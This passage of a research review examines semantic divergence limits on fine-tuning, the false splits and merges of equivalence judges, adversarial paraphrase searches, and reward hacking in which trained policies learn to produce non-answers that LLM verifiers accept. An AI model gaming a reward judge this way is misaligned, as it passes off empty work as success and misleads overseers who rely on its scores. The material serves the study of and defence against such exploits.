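The token-level columns may look more reassuring than they should. If y2 starts out 10,000 times rarer, the share it can reach under a limit of 0.1 nats falls only from 8% to 1.2%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares KL limits with limits on chi-squared divergence, which is the variance, under the base distribution, of the ratio between new and old probabilities. Squaring makes large ratios add much more to the divergence, so a chi-squared limit is much stricter about actions that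 used to be rare. Under a chi-squared limit of 0.1, y2 could reach about 4% from a starting probability of one in 100, but only about 0.03% from one in a million.

But a stricter divergence doesn't help if it is also computed over the judge's classes. If the chi-squared divergence over classes were also limited to 0.1, y2 could still reach about 66%.

### The cost of false splits

False splits have the opposite effect, because they make harmless rewording count as drift. Suppose two wordings of the same answer each have a base probability of 0.25, and a judge wrongly puts them in separate classes. Training then changes their probabilities to 0.45 and 0.05. Users get the same answer as often as before, but the measured semantic divergence is 0.45 ln(0.45/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.18 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats would forbid this change.

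Settling on one wording of an answer adds more semantic divergence the more classes the judge splits that answer into. If the judge splits an answer with a total probability of 0.5 into ten equal classes, settling on one wording adds 0.5 × ln 10, or 1.15 nats. If the judge never merged any wordings, the semantic limit would become a token-level limit again.

False splits can indirectly give the optimizer free movement if a developer compensates for them. A developer who saw harmless training runs exceed 0.1 nats might raise the limit to 0.28 to leave room for rewording. But the optimizer could use all 0.28 nats to raise the probability of the class that contains y2, which could then reach about 86% instead of 72%. If the judge makes both kinds of error, the limit can therefore block harmless changes while permitting harmful ones.

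### Why one might still want a semantic budget

A drawback of a token-level budget is that changes of style can use up most of it. Suppose a base model begins 1% of its replies with "Sure". Training it to begin every reply that way uses ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if the rest of each reply stays the same. That is nearly half of a 10-nat budget.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) supports the idea that some training mostly changes style. It compared base models with versions tuned to follow instructions and found that both ranked the same token first at most positions. The tokens that did shift were mainly stylistic, such as discourse markers, transitional words and safety disclaimers. But a disclaimer can also carry substance. If a judge treats advice with and without a warning as equivalent, a limit on semantic divergence won't stop training from removing the warning.

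More recent evidence suggests that reasoning training is different. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same method to models trained on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, which scores a group of sampled answers against one another, changed the base distribution less than training on example answers did. The tokens it shifted were closely tied to calculating, tracking constraints and making decisions. Training on example answers changed more formatting and descriptive vocabulary. Both studies identify which tokens shift but don't measure what share of the divergence comes from style, so the size of the waste remains unclear and probably depends on the type of training.

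With the same number of nats, a semantic limit is never stricter than a token-level one. But if rewording doesn't count toward the limit, a developer can set a much smaller limit without freezing the model's style. This is the main argument for limiting meaning instead of wording, and it depends on the judge's false merges being harmless.

### What token-level budgets fail to prevent

Token-level budgets can also permit large changes in behaviour, even when no judge is there to make errors. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. The base model, Mixtral, played the student, and a separate classifier rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Training capped the total divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

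Many of the trained teachers' replies were empty. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so exchanging empty replies reliably earned reward. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could switch to empty replies near the beginning and continue with little further divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used almost the whole allowance on the same switch and succeeded only partly. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 10-nat teachers in 85% of comparisons, and to that of the 20-nat teachers in 89%.

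A budget of 10 nats lets a policy make certain any behaviour that the base model produces once in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who stays silent in that way. They think the base model gives such behaviour too much probability because it can't rule out simple patterns in unfamiliar situations. They formalize this for an idealized, uncomputable predictor, and show that a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to the predictor, whatever the people the predictor learned from would have done. The experiment supports parts of this argument, but it doesn't confirm the link between high reward and simplicity, because the silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

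Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones when the total divergence budget was fixed at 10 nats, and more frequent when it was fixed at 20. The average divergence per token fell as conversations got longer, although the teacher's behaviour was no closer to the base model's. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

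A semantic limit of 10 or 20 nats would have allowed everything these teachers did. A much smaller limit could have helped if the judge distinguished silent conversations from ordinary ones. If silence has a base probability of one in 22,000, a limit of 1 nat keeps its probability below about 14%. A token-level limit of 1 nat gives the same guarantee but allows hardly any change in style.

In the same experiment, the 20-nat teachers switched from double to single spacing between turns, a change of style that fitted more student replies, and so more rewards, into the 256 tokens. The 10-nat teachers couldn't make the switch within their budget. Most equivalence judges would presumably ignore line spacing, so under a semantic budget every teacher could have made the switch without using any of the budget.

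### Penalties that depend on similarity

The nearest existing method to a semantic budget replaces KL divergence with a measure that takes similarity into account. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) gives the example of a small picture of a cat that the reference model would call "cat", one trained model "kitten" and another "table". KL divergence compares the probabilities of each token separately, so it doesn't reflect that "kitten" is closer to "cat" than "table" is.

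The penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement between two tokens counts for more the further apart they are. The distance between two tokens comes from the reference model's embeddings, and an added smoothing term makes the calculation fast. The penalty applies to the next token at each position, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it, and it lengthened each training step by only 2.5%.

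GPT-4 preferred outputs from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with a Wasserstein penalty to those from the same model trained with a KL penalty 61% of the time for summaries and 62% for dialogue. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate for summaries was 53%. These win rates measure output quality and don't show whether the penalty prevents harmful drift. When Na and colleagues put both penalties on a common scale, the two were strongly correlated (0.92), but the Wasserstein penalty tended to be more lenient.

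This method differs from a semantic budget in two ways. It compares individual tokens at the same position instead of whole outputs, so it can't identify two sentences as paraphrases if they arrange their content differently. It also doesn't group outputs into equivalence classes, so even a switch to a similar token adds a little to the measured divergence. When a judge wrongly merges two meanings into one class, an optimizer can move between them without adding any divergence, whereas an embedding that places "5" close to "50" only makes the divergence for that change too small.

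The Wasserstein distance lacks KL's strong protection against rare outputs. Without the smoothing term, moving half of the probability from one token to another gives a Wasserstein distance of half the distance between the two tokens, whether the new token was fairly common in the base model or almost impossible. Na and colleagues count it as an advantage that the Wasserstein distance stays finite when the trained model uses tokens the reference model never would. Cohen and colleagues value KL because a policy with finite KL divergence from the base policy can't do anything that was impossible under the base policy.

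*Correlated Proxies* (2024) limits how much training changes the states a policy reaches, rather than the actions it chooses. In its experiments, this prevented reward hacking while still allowing the true reward to rise. For the archive example, such a limit could compare the files that exist after each instruction is followed. It would separate y1 from y2, however alike they sound, as long as the state description records whether the files survived. Many text outputs have no such state to inspect, because their effects depend on what a reader does with them.

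### Estimating the divergence from samples

All of these bounds assume that the class probabilities are known. In practice, a developer has to estimate them from samples, which is harder than estimating token-level divergence. The developer can compute the exact probability of any text under both models, so averaging ln [P(y)/Q(y)] over the trained model's outputs gives an unbiased estimate of token-level divergence. The probability of a meaning class is not directly available from either model because it is a sum over every text the judge would put in that class.

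The obvious way to estimate the divergence is to sample from both models, sort the outputs into a shared set of classes and compare the frequencies. This tends to show drift where there is none. If the two models are identical and produce n samples each over K classes, random differences add roughly (K − 1)/n nats to the estimate when every class has a reasonable number of samples. With 20 classes and 100 samples from each model, that is about 0.19 nats, almost twice a budget of 0.1. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the error because the error is positive on every prompt.

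Rare behaviour causes an error in the other direction. If the trained model does something new in 5% of its outputs, ten samples will miss it about 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* includes a simple model in which a few meanings are common and the others become steadily rarer. Under that model, ten samples should miss at least one meaning whenever there are more than four.

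The paper uses the Good–Turing rule, which estimates the probability of unseen meanings from the number of classes that appear exactly once in the sample. Three such classes among ten samples suggest that about 30% of the probability belongs to unseen meanings. A correction for unseen classes reduced the mean squared error of semantic entropy on biomedical questions from 1.79 to 0.69 for one Gemma model. The correction estimates how many classes are missing but not what they contain, so it can't show whether an unseen class is harmful.

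Unseen classes are a more serious problem for KL divergence than for entropy. If a class appears in the trained model's samples but not in the base model's, its estimated base probability is zero and the estimated divergence is infinite. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) proves that no estimator works for every pair of distributions, however many samples it uses, unless the ratio of their probabilities is bounded. This is because a base probability can be too small to measure and still add a lot to the divergence.

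A common remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number, such as one half, to the count of every class. This makes the estimate finite but can leave it far too low. Suppose training raises a class from a base probability of one in a million to 5% and leaves the relative shares of nine other classes unchanged. The true semantic divergence is 0.49 nats. With 1,000 base samples, none of them from the rare class, smoothing gives that class an estimated base probability of about one in 2,000. Even with perfect estimates for everything else, the measured divergence would be only about 0.18 nats.

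Pillutla and colleagues avoid infinite values by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two. They prove that, for several divergences of this kind, the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of K/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. But the mixture weakens the limit on new behaviour. With equal weights, a class that the base model never produces could make up about 39% of outputs under a limit of 0.1 nats, whereas ordinary KL divergence would rule it out.

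Even thousands of samples may not give a stable value if the number of classes grows with the sample size. Kornhardt and colleagues found that the MAUVE score for one model and dataset depended on both the number of samples and the number of clusters. With the usual one cluster for every ten samples, the score was still changing at 5,000 samples.

Ciosek and colleagues get more from a small sample by using the probabilities of the sampled texts. A class must be at least as probable as all the distinct texts already found in it combined. With this lower bound, their method needed 59% as many samples as the original version of semantic entropy to detect hallucinations equally well. The bound would also help with a semantic budget if answers are short and a few wordings account for most of each class's probability. It is of little use for long outputs. A text of 200 tokens, each with a probability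 of one half, has a total probability of about 10^−60, so even a million such texts would give a lower bound of only about 10^−54.

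## Why judges trained to ignore wording can miss changes of meaning

An equivalence judge should ignore changes of wording but detect changes of meaning. Developers can train a model to ignore wording by showing it reworded versions of a text and rewarding it for giving them all the same verdict. But the model may learn to ignore small edits in general, including those that change the meaning. It would then judge some texts with different meanings to be equivalent, and a semantic budget doesn't count these false merges.

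### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways a classifier can fail when its input changes. It compares the classifier's label for an input x, D(x), with the true label, o(x), which comes from an oracle, usually a person. Suppose the classifier labels x correctly, and someone then changes x to x*.

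- A **sensitivity error** occurs if the true label stays the same and the classifier's label changes: o(x*) = o(x), but D(x*) ≠ D(x).
- An **invariance error** occurs if the true label changes and the classifier's label stays the same: o(x*) ≠ o(x), but D(x*) = D(x).

An equivalence judge compares two texts. If it correctly calls them equivalent but changes its verdict after a harmless rewording of one text, it makes a sensitivity error, which produces a false split. If someone changes a dose in one text and the judge still calls the texts equivalent, it makes an invariance error, which produces a false merge.

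The correspondence reverses when the judge correctly calls a pair different, because a rewording that flips this verdict produces a false merge. Jacobsen and colleagues likewise note that, for classifiers in general, one wrong label can count as either error, depending on which input the comparison starts from.

A classifier that gives every input the same label makes no sensitivity errors, since nothing can change its output, but it misses every change in the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use this case in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* to argue that robustness tests have to measure both kinds of error.

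Accurate classifiers can also be far too invariant. In the 2018 experiments, a network learned to tell with 100% accuracy which of two spheres a point lay on, where one sphere had ten times the radius of the other. Yet a point could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's output. A second classifier, trained on information the first had computed but not used, did not fail in this way.

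Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the training labels but not for using every feature that matters. An equivalence judge could fail for the same reason. If pairs with many shared words are nearly always equivalent in its training data, the judge may score well just by counting shared words.

### Why no distance threshold prevents both errors

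Many defences against sensitivity errors train a classifier to give the same label to a training example and every input within distance ε of it. This assumes that nearby inputs have the same true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows what goes wrong when the assumption is false.

They call a distance aligned with the oracle if inputs with the same true label are always closer together than inputs with different ones. In symbols, whenever o(x₁) = o(x) and o(x₂) ≠ o(x),

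dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

The number of characters that differ between two texts, for example, is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "The dose is 50 mg" differs from "The dose is 5 mg" by only one character, but gives ten times the dose. The paraphrase "Patients should take five milligrams" differs from it by many more.

With a misaligned distance, there is always some x for which x₂ is at least as close as x₁, so no choice of ε prevents both sensitivity and invariance errors. An ε large enough to cover x₁ also covers x₂, and training then pushes the classifier towards an invariance error. With a smaller ε, training does not prevent a sensitivity error at x₁.

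This result applies to training that enforces the same label within a fixed distance. It doesn't prove that every classifier has to trade one error for the other, since a perfect classifier would make neither. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with the true labels, which would be the obvious remedy, is as hard as the classification task itself.

An aligned distance yields a perfect classifier, which keeps one labelled example of each class and gives every new input the label of the nearest example. That label is always right because the example from the correct class is always the nearest. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others.

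The definition allows any measure of similarity, so the argument also covers scores computed from embeddings. Given one example of each meaning, a similarity score that always ranked paraphrases above texts with other meanings could sort texts into meaning classes perfectly, which would make a separate equivalence judge unnecessary.

### Certified image classifiers that people disagreed with

Tramèr and colleagues tested the tradeoff on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They used a program to try to turn one digit into another with small changes to test images, and 40 people labelled a mixture of altered and original images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit. When the program could change only a small number of pixels, it succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average.

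One of the classifiers was mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of the test images if no pixel's brightness changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 images that a program had altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 images altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it defined the correct label as the original one, even where people now saw a different digit.

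When changing a few pixels in an image had changed the digit people saw, a classifier with no robustness training agreed with people 80% of the time, while five classifiers trained to be robust agreed 27% to 58% of the time. Training against larger changes reduced agreement further. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data helped, but classifiers trained against large changes still did worse than the one with no robustness training.

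An ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so images halfway between two digits hardly ever occur. A classifier can therefore do well using features that have little to do with a digit's shape. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 in this dataset, and small changes to an image barely affect it.

### Training text classifiers to ignore synonyms

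Some changes to an image are too small to see, but any change to a text is visible, and one word can reverse its meaning. Researchers therefore usually define the harmless changes to a text with a list of permitted replacements for each word. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained classifiers with a guarantee that covers every combination of such replacements. Under the worst combinations that a search could find, their classifier labelled 75% of film reviews correctly, compared with 8% for an ordinary one. But if a permitted replacement changes the meaning, the classifier learns to ignore that change.

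*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) has the closest test of the tradeoff for equivalence judges. The paper used an entailment classifier and a classifier that decides whether two Quora questions are duplicates, which is nearly the same task as judging equivalence. A search tried to make each classifier fail by replacing words with synonyms, which should not change the correct label, or by replacing one word with its antonym, which usually should. The table shows the share of pairs on which the search succeeded against BERT, an older language model.

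| Training | Entailment: synonyms | Entailment: opposites | Duplicates: synonyms | Duplicates: opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% | 21% | 45% |
| On synonym swaps that fool the model | 22% | 57% | 15% | 36% |
| On random synonym swaps throughout | 11% | 63% | 5% | 50% |
| On both synonyms and opposites | 26% | 34% | 16% | 16% |

Training on random synonym swaps removed most sensitivity errors but added invariance errors. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed (for entailment, it was 84.0% before and 83.8% after), so a developer who checked only accuracy and robustness to rewording would have seen an improvement.

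Other results show that the tradeoff does not always occur. A milder form of synonym training reduced sensitivity errors in BERT without increasing invariance errors. Training that also pushed apart texts with opposite meanings reduced both errors compared with ordinary training, although it left more sensitivity errors than synonym training alone. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a "not" instead of replacing a word with its opposite, they found a tradeoff for duplicate questions but no significant one for entailment. The percentages somewhat overstate the error rates, because replacing a word with its opposite sometimes leaves the correct label unchanged.

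Developers still train models to ignore wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) does this for guard models, which check whether text is safe. A small LLM judge first filters the training paraphrases. One pair in the paper is a refusal to help and a suggestion to change the subject. The guard model scored the two texts 0.96 and 0.72 before training, and 0.94 and 0.93 afterwards. Treating them alike is reasonable if both are safe, but they don't mean the same thing. If the filter lets through a pair whose difference does affect safety, the guard model learns to ignore that difference too.

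### What current judges overlook

LLM judges get much broader training than the classifiers above, but they still make both errors. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven models score the similarity of two passages from 0 to 100. The passages differed only in one sentence, where the experimenters inserted "not", swapped "and" with "or", or replaced a name. All seven models lowered the score most for the inserted "not" and least for the swap of "and" and "or".

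Scores for negated sentences varied widely with the model and the length of the passage. For a single sentence and its negation, average scores ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When one sentence was negated in a passage of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of at least 90, compared with 16% for GPT-4o. A developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol and counted scores of 90 or more as equivalent would treat nearly all of these contradictory passages as equivalent.

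GPT-5.6 Sol may have detected the negation and still given a high score. As with the long summaries that differ in one dose, a high score can be reasonable as a measure of overall similarity but wrong as a judgment of equivalence.

Asking about equivalence more directly only partly solved the problem. Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma 4 a second scale that reserves its top level for completely equivalent texts. The average score for negated pairs fell from 81 to 64, but 75% of the pairs in which "and" was swapped for "or", or the reverse, still reached the top level, most often with a score of 98. Identical passages almost always got 100, so Gemma probably detected the swap but gave it little weight. Such a swap is sometimes unimportant, but in a contract it can change what someone owes.

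A stricter method produced the opposite error. Gemma broke each passage into short statements of the form subject, relation, object, and a program counted exact matches. Gemma often extracted different statements from the same text on different passes, so even identical passages averaged only 58. A pair with an altered sentence outscored an identical pair of the same length about 40% of the time.

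*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often LLM judges accept responses they should reject and reject responses they should accept. In one experiment, the researchers edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each broke a rule, and another 16 so that each complied. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations and accepted 15 of the 16 compliant transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 violations but accepted only 12 compliant transcripts. Each difference is only three transcripts, too few to rank the models. On two of the other three benchmarks, the judges did worst when only the layout changed, such as spacing or indentation, so a judge that misses violations may still be affected by layout.

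*Brittlebench* (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-5 judged whether edits to benchmark questions had preserved their meaning, and it agreed with people 94% of the time. It then rejected only five of 2,400 edited questions, so its verdicts were almost the same as those of a judge that approved every edit. If GPT-5 also approved nearly every edit in the comparison with people, then most of the 6% disagreement comes from edits that people rejected and GPT-5 accepted.

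As in the audits described earlier, nobody had optimized any of these edits against the judge.

### When a search has to satisfy a similarity score

Semantic collisions are texts with unrelated meanings that a model scores as similar. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) optimized texts to fool a paraphrase classifier of the time, which labeled them as paraphrases of unrelated questions with 97% average confidence. That classifier is several generations old, so the figure can't be applied to current LLM judges.

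Research on adversarial text provides more evidence about optimization under a semantic constraint. In these experiments, a program replaces words in a text until a classifier mislabels it. The test is fair only if the new text keeps the original meaning, so the program rejects candidates whose similarity to the original falls below a threshold. The similarity score therefore serves as an equivalence judge.

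Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the texts from two such methods had kept their meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". The averages were 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgments and added a grammar checker. Ratings rose to about 4, and the search's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%, depending on the dataset. Removing the grammar checker barely changed the success rate, so the stricter thresholds caused nearly all of the fall.

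Much of the original success therefore seems to have come from changes of meaning that the score let through. But the stricter thresholds also exclude some valid rewordings. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that people accepted some replacements that scored below those thresholds. Setting a threshold on any distance that is misaligned with meaning involves the same trade-off between letting through changes of meaning and rejecting paraphrases.

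Hauser and colleagues had people rate single-word replacements in context, using four methods of replacing words. Depending on the method, only 3% to 24% of the replacements scored above "somewhat agree" that the meaning was the same. The method with the strictest threshold for sentence similarity had the lowest share, because it chose words that fitted the sentence without checking whether they resembled the originals.

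A text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if all of them were. If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid, independently of the others, about 6% of texts with two replacements would be valid, and about 1% with three. They estimated that 96% to 99% of the successful texts had not preserved the meaning. This estimate is rough because replacements in the same text are not independent, but the problem is clearly large.

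Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept replacements with higher similarity scores. But a score that is informative on average can still fail as a constraint, because the search keeps only texts that change the classifier's output, and changing the meaning is an easy way to do that.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the changes that the scores miss. One method took its replacements from a synonym dictionary, but only 20% of its 26,600 replacements were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 75% were synonyms of the word in some other sense. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" in travel advice but not in a film review.

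Similarity scores for whole sentences hardly distinguished these cases. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. A score for single words separated opposites from true synonyms almost perfectly, because its developers had adjusted the embeddings to do this. But it was only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one.

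Chiang and Lee also examined the stricter method that Morris and colleagues had built. Its replacements were often ungrammatical forms of the original verb. These score as highly similar to the original, and the grammar checker tended to miss them. In a separate test, Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors. With fewer changes of meaning available, the search found replacements that passed because of this weakness in the checker.

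## What happens when a model is trained against an equivalence judge

Reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the texts, whereas the searches in the previous section altered one text at a time. Most of the evidence on how reliable judges are under this kind of training comes from judges that compare an answer with a reference. For such a judge, the only meaning class is the set of answers that match the reference, so rejecting a right answer is a false split and accepting a wrong one is a false merge.

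### The cost of rejecting right answers

Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on mathematics problems before training any policy. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two people on 1,000 sampled examples (kappa of 0.93).

Three common rule-based checkers had a precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) of at least 99% on every set. Their recall (the share of right answers they accepted) was lower. The paper reports an average recall of 86%, which matches the simplest checker. The other two, which can parse formulas, averaged 92% and 93%. On science questions, all three accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

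To measure how these rejections affect training, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards from different verifiers. The model averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 55.0 after training with a rule-based checker. With a hybrid verifier, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked answers the rules had rejected, the average rose to 57.3. Training with the hybrid verifier took about 26% longer, but giving the rule-based run more computing power did not close the gap. False splits therefore slowed this policy's improvement without stopping it.

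### A more accurate verifier that a policy exploited

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small language model to give better verdicts. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. They used it in the hybrid verifier and had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The training reward jumped after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's grades did not rise with it, and they fell steeply towards the end of training. The policy had started to produce outputs that contained no solution, and the verifier accepted them.

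The table shows how each verifier did on the answers that the rules had rejected, and how the policy scored after training with that verifier. The policy scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the later collapse.

| Model that re-examined rejected answers | Precision | Recall | Benchmark average | Did the policy exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | 55.0 | No |
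| Small model, not fine-tuned | 68% | 49% | 57.3 | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 55.6 | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 57.0 | No |

Ordinary accuracy tests gave no indication that training would fail with one version of the hybrid verifier and succeed with the other. On answers to problems from the training set, the complete verifier had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3% with the fine-tuned model, and 98.6% and 96.8% without fine-tuning.

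The same failure occurred on two other datasets. On a second set of mathematics problems, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored 55.5, while the one trained with rules alone scored 58.7. On science questions, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 200 steps. The best checkpoint scored 35.9 on a science benchmark, slightly below the model's 36.4 before training.

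Fine-tuning a verifier does not always lead to this result. General-Verifier is another fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, and policies trained with it got the highest scores on both of these other datasets. But when Huang and colleagues tested the verifiers directly with 13 kinds of non-answer to 471 problems, General-Verifier accepted one kind 29% of the time. The small model without fine-tuning accepted several kinds on more than 20% of problems, although the policy never exploited it in training. These tests therefore don't show which of a verifier's errors a policy will find.

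Larger general models accepted fewer non-answers, but a large model could still accept many. Averaged over all 13 kinds of non-answer, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%, while a version of the same size specialised for mathematics accepted 12.0%.

xVerify, which returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning, held up best. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted hardly any non-answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the training reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was still at its highest at the end of training. They suggest two reasons. Text in an answer can mislead a verifier that reasons before its verdict, but a direct verifier has no reasoning to mislead. Training on bare verdicts may also teach a verifier to ignore irrelevant features. However, this was a single run, and xVerify was twice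 the size of the exploited verifier and had different training data, so the form of the verdict may not be the only cause.

### Exposure and the first exploited error

Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the small model without fine-tuning. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation that a developer can test before training. A policy can learn to repeat a flawed pattern only if it sometimes produces the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it. Exposure is the product of these two rates:

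exposure = (how often the policy produces the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Multiplying a pattern's exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the number of rewards the pattern should earn per step. In one run with 256 responses per step, the starting policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted that pattern 61% of the time, so it should earn about 3.3 rewards per step. The judge accepted another pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.6% of responses, so it should earn about 1.4. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60 and never exploited the second.

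Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns of non-answer, 13 of them from Huang and colleagues. They used a rule-based checker, which did not affect the reward, to identify wrong answers. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of outputs that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

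Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses contained one of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues taught it to produce them by replacing some of its fine-tuning examples with non-answers. They made three versions of the policy, and each kind of non-answer made up a different share of the examples in each version (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%). The same judge therefore faced policies that favoured different patterns. If only the judge's weaknesses mattered, all three versions should have exploited the same pattern first.

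Across 36 runs with seven judges, the policy exploited at least one pattern in 12. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, meaning the rate at which the policy produced the pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five, it ranked first on neither rate.

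Lyu and colleagues tested the same idea in six more runs, each with only two patterns in the fine-tuning data. Together, the two patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of the two rates alone predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure predicted the right pattern in all six runs.

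Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns will be exploited at all. Over the 24 runs with the four main judges, its AUROC was 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the judge's acceptance rate alone and 0.379, worse than chance, for the judge's ordinary accuracy. Among these few judges, the more accurate ones were not safer. The fine-tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one.

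Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the 12 runs, each exploited pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the time until exploitation begins, and the timing of the runs followed this rule closely. In the six later runs, exploitation began somewhat early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

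### What happens after the first exploit

Blocking one pattern did little to protect the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. In both, the policy exploited a different pattern after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. In two other repeats, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these four runs.

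Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict how a run will end. In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Early in training, a pattern spreads fastest if it earns many rewards. Once most responses contain one accepted pattern, only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate earns more reward than average. A pattern's acceptance rate therefore matters more later in training, provided the policy still produces that pattern occasionally.

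### Why policies exploited judges only on hard problems

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Some patterns had high exposure on easy problems, but the policy didn't exploit the judge there. Twelve pairs of runs each shared a judge and starting policy but differed in problem difficulty. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

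The training method probably explains this. GRPO compares eight responses to the same problem. It subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. The resulting value determines how strongly the update favours each response. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that response gets a value of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of the six gets only 0.54. At first, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of responses to easy ones. A non-answer that the judge accepted therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on the update if the problem was hard than if it was easy.

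The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could explain part of the contrast. But the calculation suggests that a judge's errors do the most damage when the policy produces few right answers to offset them.

### Seeding, scale and newer judges

The main limitation of this experiment is that Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns. In three runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing. At the rate they occur naturally, the patterns would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step even if the judge had accepted every one, while no pattern in the 36 runs succeeded with fewer than 1.92 rewards per step. The experiment shows which pattern a policy exploits first when several are available, but not how such patterns arise.

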